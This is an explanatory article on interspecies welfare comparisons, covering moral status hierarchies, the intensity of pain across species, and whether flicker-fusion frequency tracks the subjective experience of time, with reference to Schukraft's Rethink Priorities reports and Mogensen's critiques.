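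Kagan also uses an example about inequality. Suppose that a mouse's welfare can reach 10 on some scale and a person's can reach 100. A mouse at 9 is doing almost as well as a mouse can, while a person at 10 is doing terribly. Anyone who gives priority to the worse off must apparently help the mouse first, because 9 is less than 10. Kagan finds this impossible to accept and avoids it by considering moral status when he judges who is worse off. The philosopher Tatjana Višak concluded instead that any theory of welfare that puts mice so far below people must be false. The problem doesn't arise for someone who simply adds up welfare and gives no priority to the worse off.

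The two sides had already argued about speciesism, the practice of favouring one's own species without justification. Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, argued that Singer had not shown it to be a mere prejudice, and that most people instead hold a view he called modal personism. Singer's reply, *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), describes Kagan as suggesting that an individual's interests count for more if typical adults of its species are persons. Singer objected that natural law ethicists had long defended this idea and that critics had already answered them at length. Jaquet, in *What’s Wrong with Speciesism*, presents Kagan's critique as a dilemma about how to read the principle of equal consideration of interests. On one reading the principle has counterexamples, and on the other Singer's argument assumes its conclusion.

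Kagan later developed a "limited hierarchy" in which animals differ in status but all people are equal. This avoids the conclusion that an astrophysicist counts for more than a social media influencer. Sebo (2019) thought Kagan made a surprisingly strong case, but found it less persuasive where it relied on intuitions about simple, idealised cases (the example of the mouse and the person is one), because our intuitions about animals are probably deeply speciesist.

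Kagan guesses that there are about six levels of moral status. Even if he is right, a donor would need to know whether each level counts for slightly more than the one below it or ten times as much.

### One formula for both views

Schukraft proposed a measure that both sides can use, called status-adjusted welfare. It is an animal's welfare multiplied by its moral status, which ranges from 0 to 1. Unitarians give every being with moral standing a status of 1, so for them status-adjusted welfare equals welfare.

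Suppose a donor can help either 1,000 carp, which would each gain 2 units of welfare, or 100 pigs, which would each gain 10. These numbers are invented.

| Status-adjusted welfare | 1,000 carp | 100 pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Unitarian (both have status 1) | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Hierarchical (carp 0.1, pigs 0.5) | 200 | 500 |

The carp have the higher total if their status is more than half that of the pigs. A donor unsure whether carp or pigs are conscious would also multiply each species' total by the probability that the species is conscious.

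In the second row, one pig's gain counts 25 times as much as one carp's, because the pig gains five times as much welfare and has five times the status. A hierarchist can defend this if pigs have higher status for a separate reason, such as an ability to plan. But if pigs' larger capacity for welfare alone explains both their larger gain and their higher status, the calculation counts the same fact twice. Schukraft therefore preferred to say that capacity for welfare does not itself raise an animal's status, although traits such as self-awareness may affect both.

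The formula also assumes that small benefits add up. The philosopher Jean Kazez doubts that any number of slightly happy squirrels is worth one very happy chimpanzee. Schukraft thought Kazez was probably wrong, because there seems to be no principled point on the scale at which small pleasures should stop adding up to a large one.

### Horta's objections

In comments on the first report, the philosopher Oscar Horta objected to both parts of the framework. He thought moral status conflicts with impartiality, the principle that equal interests count equally. He argued that an impartial judge can weigh a person's and a mouse's interests in staying alive differently, because those interests may differ, but that giving their equal interests different weights is partiality. Schukraft replied that he had little sympathy for the hierarchical view, but that too many thoughtful people hold it for him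 to dismiss it completely. Horta answered that thoughtful people have defended almost every view and can be biased.

His objection to capacity for welfare was more practical. Suppose someone must cause either some pain to a man or slightly worse pain to a fish, and the fish has the lower capacity for welfare. Other things being equal, it would be wrong to hurt the fish, because its pain would be worse. The choice should depend on the interest at stake, and most real choices involve animals in very different situations.

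Schukraft agreed that realized welfare is what ultimately matters, and that capacity is irrelevant when the suffering is mild enough for all the animals to feel it. But fishing and fish farming seem to put fish in some of the worst conditions they could experience. If some kinds of fish can suffer more than others, those kinds are probably suffering more now.

Horta still worried that people would use capacity as a rule of thumb and assume that a mammal's interests outweigh a fish's, whatever their situations or numbers. Anyone who treats a species' moral weight as a fixed multiplier could easily make this mistake. A donor can avoid it by estimating what each animal would gain in its actual situation, and using capacity only to judge how large that gain could be.

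Horta also saw no reason why complex experiences should be more intense than simple ones. Pain gives an animal a motive to act, and a simple animal may need as strong a motive as a complex one. Schukraft said that much of his confidence in differences between species came from non-hedonistic theories of welfare. This left open whether the feelings themselves differ, a question he took up in his fifth report.

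### Why the intensity range matters

How good or bad an experience is depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species* examines intensity. An animal's intensity range is the span from its most intense suffering to its most intense pleasure. Improving honey bees' lives would do little good per bee if the worst pain a bee can feel is like a stubbed toe, but it could do a great deal if a typical bee's pain is worse than the worst human migraine.

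Schukraft distinguished what an animal could possibly feel from what members of its species commonly feel. Suppose pigs and chickens can both reach any intensity from −100 to +100, but pigs commonly range from −90 to +90 and chickens only from −10 to +10. If it costs ten times as much to move an animal one point outside its common range as one point inside it, the same amount of money will usually help pigs more than chickens, even though their possible ranges are identical.

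Some variation between species would not be surprising, because even among people, the same mild stimulus can be intensely painful to one person and barely noticeable to another.

### Do more sophisticated minds feel more?

Schukraft found that "cognitive sophistication" covers many separate abilities, most of which could either widen or narrow an animal's range of pleasure and pain, although many people assume that cleverer animals suffer more.

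Memory and foresight, for example, can make pain either worse or easier to bear. A person can dread pain before it starts, but can also take comfort in knowing that it will end. The philosopher Sahar Akhtar suggested that the worst-off animals may be those with only a rudimentary sense of time, which can anticipate pain but not its end. Schukraft thought that many birds and mammals might be in this position. Understanding also has mixed effects. Unlike a dog at the vet, someone getting a flu jab knows it is worthwhile. But people judge pain to be more severe when they think it is unfair, and a dog may be incapable of that thought.

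The ability to direct attention seems more likely to reduce pain. Bjekić and colleagues found in 2018 that people who are better at ignoring irrelevant information are less sensitive to pain in experiments. Animals that can't turn their attention away from pain may feel it more intensely.

An evolutionary argument also suggests that simpler animals feel more intense pain. Pain teaches animals what to avoid, but very intense pain is distracting, so natural selection should favour pain just strong enough for the animal to learn. Animals that learn slowly may need stronger pain. In his first report, Schukraft noted that on this reasoning humans might, on average, have the least intense pain of any animal. In his fifth, he called the argument entirely speculative, because learning may depend less on how much something hurts than on how regularly the pain follows the action.

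Lifespan complicates the argument further, because an insect that lives for a few weeks has little time to benefit from what it learns. Some researchers therefore suspect that short-lived animals are less sensitive to pain. So an animal that learns slowly and dies young could feel either stronger or weaker pain than a mammal. This is a serious problem for the trait-by-trait method in Rethink Priorities' *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status*, because researchers may not know whether a trait should raise or lower an animal's score.

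Schukraft was more confident that emotional complexity widens the range. Emotions can be worse than physical pain or add to it. In a 2011 study, severe depression reduced people's wellbeing by about 80% on average, nearly twice as much as extreme pain or discomfort, though the margins of error were wide. Social bonds can reduce suffering or increase it. Chickens and zebrafish recover better from stressful events in company, but isolation harms social animals.

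It is hard to know which animals have such emotions. Fruit flies that researchers shake repeatedly over several days lose interest in sweet food, much as depressed people lose interest in things they once enjoyed. But experimenters have also reported learned helplessness, another component of depression, in a cockroach leg connected only to its own cluster of nerve cells, so behaviour that resembles depression may not require any feeling. Emotions may also matter less at the extremes, where physical pain can crowd out everything else.

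### Why no measure settles the question

A direct measure of intensity would make these arguments unnecessary. One candidate is gamma oscillations, fast rhythmic brain activity that researchers can record with electrodes on the scalp. In a 2019 study by Hu and Iannetti, people with stronger gamma activity tended to report more pain, and experiments on mice and rats showed a similar pattern. The correlation across people was 0.29, so differences in gamma activity accounted for only about 8% of the variation in their pain ratings.

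A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the report raised a more basic objection. Pain has a sensory intensity and an unpleasantness, and either can change without the other. Gamma activity seems to reflect the sensory intensity, but the unpleasantness is what matters morally. Schukraft admitted that his report had blurred the distinction and asked whether the two were correlated closely enough for gamma activity to serve as a rough proxy. The commenter replied that activity in the nerve endings that detect damage is also correlated with unpleasantness, yet nobody would use it to measure suffering. Expecting pain can also increase its unpleasantness more than its sensory intensity, so a sensory measure could miss much of the suffering of an anxious farm animal.

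Behaviour is easier to observe, but it is hard to compare across species. Researchers have developed scales for judging pain from the faces of rats, rabbits, horses and piglets, but the scales have no common unit, and insects cannot make facial expressions. Tradeoff experiments show what an animal prefers. For example, fruit flies will endure a stronger shock for alcohol than for sugar. But if one animal works less hard for food than another, it may enjoy the food less or dislike the work more.

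Heart rate, hormones and other bodily signs respond to too many things besides pain. A 2015 review found too little evidence to support widespread use of any of them as an objective measure of pain, even in human patients.

### Mammals and very faint feelings

Schukraft reached two main conclusions, both tentative, and said that he could not put probabilities on them.

Schukraft thought it more reasonable to believe that humans have roughly the same intensity range as other mammals than that the human range is much wider. Mammals share most of the brain circuits involved in pleasure, pain and basic emotions, and they behave similarly when these circuits are active. The number of neurons varies enormously among mammals, but he found nothing in the literature to suggest that intensity depends on it. One reader doubted that these similarities were enough, and found it hard to believe that a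 sloth, with its slow metabolism, feels things as intensely as a person. The conclusion covers only intensity, so humans could still have a larger capacity for welfare if friendship and knowledge are part of welfare. Schukraft did not know how mammals compare with birds, fish or invertebrates.

He also thought it unlikely that any animal with feelings has only extremely mild ones, with its worst suffering like a gentle muscle spasm and its greatest joy like eating unseasoned lentils. The activist Matt Ball had written that an insect's strongest sensation would be "the palest hint of a feeling". Schukraft replied that pleasure and pain evolved to motivate animals, and that feelings too faint to notice would not motivate them. He thought it equally unlikely that any animal has only extreme feelings, because constant agony or bliss would leave it unable to make decisions.

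### Range and resolution

The argument against very faint feelings assumes that motivation depends on a feeling's absolute intensity. A commenter on Schukraft's summary of the report questioned this. If two creatures were identical except that one felt everything ten times as intensely, they could still behave in exactly the same way, because both would prefer the same things in the same order.

Suppose an insect values a piece of food at +5 and a shock at −8, so it won't accept the shock to get the food. It would make the same choice if the values were +0.05 and −0.08. Multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves the animal's choices unchanged, and natural selection can act only on what the animal does.

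Schukraft had anticipated part of this objection in the report. He doubted that it made sense to call an insect's feelings faint yet strongly motivating, since a person who went to great lengths to avoid mild pain would seem disordered. But that person also feels much stronger pains, and an insect might not. Replying to the commenter, he accepted that motivation might depend on relative intensity. If so, his argument gives little reason to reject the idea that insects' feelings are very faint. The argument that slow learners need stronger pain has the same weakness, because the pain may only need to be strong compared with the animal's other feelings.

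The commenter then suggested that animals with more decisions to make need a wider range. A creature with only three levels of pleasure could not rank eating, mating, sleeping and escaping very finely. Schukraft answered that evolution could instead put the levels closer together. The range of a pain scale is the distance between its ends, while its resolution is how finely the animal can distinguish intensities between them. A scale from 0 to 10 in steps of 1 has eleven levels, and so does a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. He guessed that finer resolution would be more efficient, but said he was speculating.

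The philosopher Henry Shevlin has since described the same alternatives in an unpublished draft. On his "compression" account, a richer ability to evaluate things divides a fixed range of pleasure and pain into finer steps, while on his "expansion" account it widens the range. Nobody has shown which is right. A simple animal could therefore have a few levels of pain that are all mild, or a few levels that include agony.

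More recent work on affective scales also considers how much energy intense pain might require. If more intense pain requires more neural activity, and so more energy, natural selection should favour milder pain wherever it produces the same behaviour. An insect could flee danger quickly because its threshold for responding is low, even if it feels very little. This argument weakens Schukraft's case further, but it depends on the unproven assumption that stronger feelings need stronger signals.

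Experiments could provide better evidence about resolution than about range. If an animal reacts slightly more strongly to slightly stronger stimuli, it can probably distinguish several levels of harm, although reflexes can be graded too. Measuring how much energy its nervous system uses might provide some evidence about range. But the evidence linking stronger brain signals to worse pain comes mainly from humans and other vertebrates, and it does not show how much pain a given signal would produce in a fly.

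## Does time pass more slowly for some animals, and can flicker vision show it?

In his third report, *The Subjective Experience of Time*, Schukraft (2020) argued that what matters about the length of a pain is how long it feels to the animal, which may differ from its length on a clock. An animal's rate of subjective experience is the number of subjective moments it has per unit of clock time. The world would look something like a slow-motion film to an animal with a faster rate than ours. In Rethink Priorities' *Research summary*, Schukraft suggested that a zebra finch might always experience time as people do during a car crash, while a leatherback turtle might see the world sped up fourfold.

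### Felt duration

Schukraft treats the badness of a pain as its felt intensity multiplied by its felt duration. As an invented example, suppose a finch and a turtle both feel a pain of intensity 5 for ten minutes of clock time. If the finch's rate of subjective experience is twice a human's and the turtle's is a quarter of a human's, the finch feels the equivalent of 20 human minutes of pain and the turtle 2.5. The badness of the pain is then 100 for the finch and 12.5 for the turtle.

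He argued for this by analogy with intensity. Two animals that receive the same electric shock may suffer differently, and the shock's moral importance depends on how much it hurts, not on how strong the current is. He saw no reason to treat duration differently.

Felt duration differs from remembered duration. If someone with short-term memory loss stubs a toe, the pain is just as bad even though they form no memory of it. Schukraft did not think boredom changes the rate of experience, because even when a dull afternoon may seem endless, nobody appears to move in slow motion and a favourite song keeps its tempo. Experimenters can also distort people's judgements of time. When an unexpected picture interrupts a series of identical ones, it seems to last longer than the rest, but sounds and flickering lights that accompany it do not seem to slow down.

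Felt duration matters on all three main theories of welfare, because any plausible version of them gives some weight to how experiences feel. It also directly affects realized welfare, since a faster rate of experience makes everything the animal actually experiences feel longer, including the mild experiences. A wide intensity range shows only how bad an animal's life could get, and the animal may never come near that limit. Someone who shares Horta's doubts about capacity for welfare would therefore still have a reason to care about felt duration.

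### The evidence that species differ

Schukraft estimated a roughly 70% chance that some animals, for at least half of their waking lives, have a rate of subjective experience at least twice that of some other animals. This would be true if flies had twice the rate of eels, even if chickens and humans had the same rate. He doubted that another hundred hours of reading would change his estimate by more than ten percentage points, but thought new experiments could move it below 50% or above 90%.

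Small animals react very quickly. Some flies startle within 5 milliseconds, while a person takes 30 to 50 milliseconds to blink at a puff of air. The smallest land mammals react about 17 times faster than the largest. But many of these reactions are reflexes, which reveal little about conscious experience. Small animals also move faster, and relative to the speed of their movements, the largest land mammals' reaction delay is only about twice that of the smallest.

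People often report that time slowed down in an accident or in combat. In one survey, 15 of 28 fighter pilots who had ejected from their aircraft reported this. If the reports are accurate, the rate of experience can change within one person, which makes it more plausible that the rate varies between species. The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks that people in danger have far more thoughts per second than usual. The neuroscientist David Eagleman and his colleagues suspect instead that fear produces richer memories, which make the event seem longer afterwards. Schukraft thought it slightly more likely than not that people's rate of experience never actually changes.

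Birdsong is harder to dismiss as a reflex. The sound waves in a zebra finch's contact call repeat every 1.5 to 2 milliseconds. Humans can't hear detail that fast, but other finches can, which may require a faster rate of experience. But Schukraft pointed out that a fluent speaker can follow rapid speech that a learner cannot, without experiencing time any differently. Finches may likewise be better at processing song, or they might store the sound in fine detail and process it more slowly.

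### Thirteen proxies

Schukraft discussed measurable traits that might track the rate of subjective experience, and grouped them under three headings. The table lists thirteen, but he did not number them and they could be counted differently.

| Group | Proxies |
|---|---|
| Neurological | Distance between neurons; time for a signal to cross a synapse; thickness of nerve fibres; insulation of nerve fibres; firing rate of neurons |
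| Behavioural | Reaction time; speed of conscious decisions; attentional blink |
| Temporal resolution | Flicker vision; resolution of hearing; resolution of smell; temporal integration window; rhythm of brain waves |

The neurological proxies concern how fast a brain can send signals. Grey parrots have about as many neurons as owl monkeys in a brain half the size, so their signals travel shorter distances. A faster brain might have faster experiences, but the extra speed might benefit only unconscious processing. Schukraft thought firing rate was probably a poor proxy, because it varies greatly between parts of one brain but little between the same parts in different mammals.

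Among the behavioural proxies, the attentional blink comes closest to measuring conscious experience. When people look for two targets in a rapid series of images, they usually spot both if the targets are 100 milliseconds or more than 700 milliseconds apart. If the gap is about 300 milliseconds, they often miss the second. Schukraft suggested training other animals on the same task to compare how long the lapse lasts.

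Temporal resolution is how finely a sense can separate events in time. Honey bees can distinguish two odours that arrive 6 milliseconds apart, and fruit flies can do so when the gap is 33 milliseconds.

From these proxies, Schukraft estimated that rates of subjective experience span at most two orders of magnitude, if they differ at all. He put humans near the middle, so other animals' rates are unlikely to be more than ten times faster or slower than ours. He also estimated that songbirds and honey bees experience 2 to 10 times as many moments per second as humans. Songbirds' hearing has a resolution 3 to 5 times finer than ours, and their neurons are densely packed. Honey bees process both sights and smells quickly. But these measurements of senses and brains support the range only if the rate of subjective experience rises with them.

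The resulting rankings differ greatly from rankings by neuron count. A honey bee has only about a million neurons, but it ranks as faster than an elephant on these measures.

It is also unclear what a single rate for a whole animal would mean. A commenter asked whether to use the faster rate, the sum or something else if an animal's vision and hearing run at different speeds. Schukraft said he had thought about this for some time and had no clear answer.

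### Measuring flicker vision

The most widely studied proxy is critical flicker-fusion frequency (CFF), the frequency at which a flickering light starts to look steady. In his fourth report, *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?* (2020), Schukraft collected CFF values for 70 species.

Researchers measure CFF in two ways. In a behavioural test, they might reward a chicken with food for choosing a flickering window over a steady one, then raise the flicker frequency until the chicken can no longer tell the two apart. In a retinal test, they record the eye's electrical response to flashes and find the frequency at which the response no longer keeps up with the flashes. The retinal test often gives higher values, because the eye can register a flicker that the animal does not perceive. Schukraft thought the behavioural test might be more relevant to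 experience, although passing it doesn't prove that an animal is conscious.

| Animal | CFF (Hz) | Relative to humans |
|---|---|---|
| European eel | 14 | 0.23 |
| Trout | 27 | 0.45 |
| Human | 60 | 1 |
| Salmon | 72 | 1.20 |
| Chicken | 87 | 1.45 |
| Tsetse fly | 145 | 2.42 |
| Honey bee | 200 | 3.33 |

About two thirds of the species studied have lower values than humans.

The argument for linking fast vision to felt time is evolutionary. Fast vision uses energy, so natural selection should favour it only where something important happens quickly and the animal can respond. If a good response requires a conscious decision, the animal would also benefit from more subjective time to make it. A ground squirrel that sees a hawk must judge whether the hawk has seen it, whether it can reach its burrow and which alarm call to give. Its CFF is 120 Hz, and Schukraft thought a faster rate of experience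 would help it. A tsetse fly has even faster vision, but if its behaviour is mostly hard-wired, it has few decisions to make and would gain little from more subjective time.

This argument applies only to some animals. Animals in dim places tend to have low CFFs because fast vision helps them little. Bats rely on hearing and rats on their whiskers, so their CFFs may not indicate how quickly they experience the world. Even in animals that depend on sight, fast vision may serve reflexes that never reach consciousness, such as the movements that keep a hummingbird steady in flight.

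CFF can also change while felt time apparently stays the same. In mice it falls from about 44 Hz in bright light to 18 Hz in dim light. People's CFF also falls in dim light, but a fly in a darkened room looks blurrier rather than faster, and its buzz stays at the same pitch. So if CFF is linked to felt time, the link must be with the highest CFF a species can reach rather than its CFF at a given moment.

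Gavin Taylor, a former visual neuroscientist, suggested in the comments that researchers measure decisions directly. Bumblebees can take more than ten seconds to choose between two options, although he expected their CFF to exceed 100 Hz. He proposed comparing how long two closely related species, one with twice the CFF of the other, take to choose between flickering or moving targets, which would help separate decision speed from visual speed.

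### Two experiments on people

Schukraft described two experiments that bear on the link in humans. In 2007, Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman dropped 20 people 31 metres into a net. During the fall, each person tried to read digits on a device whose lights alternated rapidly. The researchers had already measured how fast the lights could alternate before the digits became unreadable under normal conditions. On average, people judged their own fall to have lasted 36% longer than other people's falls, but they were no better at reading the digits than under normal conditions.

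If time really slowed down for the participants, CFF did not detect it, which is evidence against using CFF as a proxy. If they only exaggerated in memory how long the fall lasted, there was no change to detect, and the experiment is not evidence about the proxy either way. The researchers did not ask whether time had seemed to slow down. The participants also knew they were safe, and the sample was small.

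Hagura and colleagues found a different pattern in 2012. Images shown to people just before a rapid reaching movement seemed to last longer, and flicker seemed slower, than when nobody reached. People also detected more letters in a rapid sequence, so the effect was not limited to how long things seemed to last. This is some evidence that felt time and visual speed can change together. But the study tested only vision, and a commenter suggested that people preparing to reach may simply be concentrating on what they see. Testing hearing at the same moment would show whether experience as a whole speeds up.

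### The 40% estimate

Schukraft put the chance that CFF roughly tracks felt time under ideal conditions at about 40%. He started from a 45% chance that people sometimes experience real changes in the rate of time. If they do, he thought it 90% likely that species differ in that rate, and if they don't, 55% likely. The overall chance that species differ is then about 71% (0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.55). If species do differ, he thought it 55% likely that CFF roughly tracks the differences under ideal conditions, which brings the final figure to about 39% (0.71 × 0.55).

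He defined "ideal conditions" as comparisons between mammals or birds that are active by day and rely mainly on vision. If species do differ in their experience of time, he gave only a 1% chance that CFF tracks the differences under all conditions. The 40% figure therefore gives little support to comparisons involving eels or bees.

Schukraft warned against using ratios of critical flicker-fusion frequency (CFF) as multipliers in cost-effectiveness estimates. For example, a chicken's CFF is 87 Hz and a human's is 60 Hz, a ratio of 1.45. Used as a multiplier, that ratio would make an hour of a chicken's pain equivalent to 87 minutes of a person's. But even if a higher CFF does mean a faster rate of subjective experience, a CFF 45% higher need not mean a rate 45% higher.

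The same method gives odd results for other animals. It implies that an hour of pain feels 2.7 times as long to a salmon as to a trout. In one study, young cuttlefish had a CFF of 42 Hz and adults 24 Hz, so an hour would feel over 40% shorter to an adult cuttlefish than to a young one. The chicken's CFF is uncertain by about 9 Hz either way, so its multiplier could be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.6.

A more cautious donor could give the multiplier a 39% weight and otherwise assume that chickens and humans are the same. The average is then 1 + 0.39 × 0.45, or about 1.18. This still assumes that the ratio is right whenever CFF tracks felt time at all.

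### Does felt duration matter?

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen questions the first step of this reasoning. He accepts that felt duration may vary, but argues that no known account of what felt duration is makes it plausible that it affects welfare in itself.

Phillips and the philosopher Valtteri Arstila favour an account on which time seems slow when conscious thoughts speed up relative to outside events. Mogensen finds this plausible for emergencies, but he does not think a pain is worse merely because the sufferer's other thoughts are moving faster. Faster thoughts might increase dread and make the pain more intense, but the pain would then be worse because of its intensity. There may also be no common unit for comparing the amount of thinking in a person and a bee.

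On another account, experience comes in separate frames, and an event feels longer if it contains more of them. Mogensen considered two reasons why extra frames might make pain worse. One is that an animal with finer resolution could feel peaks that coarser resolution averages out. Suppose badness is the square of intensity, and a pain has intensity 2 in one moment and 8 in the next. The total badness is 68 for an animal that feels both moments separately, but 50 for one that feels the average of 5 twice. If the pain is a steady 5, the total is 50 for both animals, so this doesn't show that extra frames make pain worse in general.

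The other possible reason is that there are unconscious gaps between the frames. If frames become more frequent without becoming shorter, pain fills more of each second. This effect has a limit. If each frame lasts as long as the gap after it, for example, closing all the gaps can only double the pain. And the pain would be worse because it takes up more clock time, the measure Schukraft wanted to replace.

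Many people find felt duration most compelling when they imagine a computer simulating someone's whole life, once over decades and once in under an hour. The simulated people have the same experiences in the same order and can't tell which run they are in, so it seems both lives must be equally good. Mogensen replied with a simpler case to show that one experience can be worse than another even if those having them can't tell them apart. Two minds have almost no memory, and one is in constant pain for one second while the other is in the same pain for two. Every instant of the shorter pain matches an instant of the longer one, and neither mind could tell the two pains apart, but the longer pain is surely worse.

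Mogensen's *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* responds to Schukraft's analogy between duration and intensity. When someone touches a hot stove, how much the burn hurts matters, rather than the stove's temperature. By the same reasoning, how long the burn hurts matters, rather than how long the hand touched the stove, and a clock can measure how long the burn hurts. Mogensen was no more sceptical than Schukraft that rates of experience vary between species, but he gave a 10–30% chance that they differ in a way that matters morally, against Schukraft's 70%. Replacing Schukraft's 71% with Mogensen's range, and leaving the other steps unchanged, lowers the average multiplier for chickens from 1.18 to between 1.02 and 1.07.

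*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, gives the fullest reply in defense of the account based on speed of thought. It accepts that a racing mind doesn't make a headache worse. But it argues that if someone's thoughts sped up one kind at a time, the person would at some point stop noticing racing thoughts and see the world slow down instead. It suggests that the thoughts that sped up at that point are the ones that make up the person.

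Welfare matters because it is good or bad for someone, so on this view we should measure it over the subject's own time instead of clock time. The total is ∫E(t)T′(t)dt, where E(t) is how good or bad the experience is at clock time t, in seconds, and T′(t) is how fast subjective time passes relative to clock time. A minute of pain at intensity 5 totals 300 if subjective time passes at the normal rate and 600 if it passes twice as fast.

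The author concedes Mogensen's objection that people may be their feelings as much as their thoughts. If so, faster thinking does not mean there is more of the person to suffer. But the reply does explain why extreme cases are hard to dismiss. If someone lived through decades of joy and grief in an arcade game that took a few minutes, it would be hard to persuade them that only a few minutes of their life had passed.

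Even if the thesis is right, it gives little support to using CFF as a measure of subjective time. Its author argues that extra frames without faster thought would only make experience more detailed, and a flicker test measures how much detail an animal can see. Mogensen also notes that the speed-of-thought account fits poorly with evidence from CFF. To justify a multiplier for chickens, someone would have to show that birds with faster vision also think faster, which is close to what Taylor's experiment would test.

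### What the Moral Weight Project did with time

Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project still used CFF. It cited Schukraft's 70% and 40% and adjusted its welfare ranges by each species' CFF, discounted for the chance that CFF doesn't track felt time. This partly follows his warning, since the project did not apply the raw ratios. Multiplying the two percentages together would count the chance that species differ twice, because the 40% already includes it.

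The adjustment is applied to animals the 40% doesn't cover. Nine of the project's eleven species, including carp, shrimp and silkworms, are neither mammals nor birds.

A welfare range measures intensity at a given time, but the project's headline figures also include the adjustment for felt time and the probability that the animal is sentient. For chickens, the median is 0.332 of the human range and the 95th percentile is 0.869. For octopuses, the 95th percentile is 1.471, and Rethink Priorities says that the adjustment helps some models give animals a wider range than humans. A donor who agrees with Mogensen would need the figures without this adjustment, while one who agrees with Schukraft would double-count the rate of experience by multiplying the figures by it.
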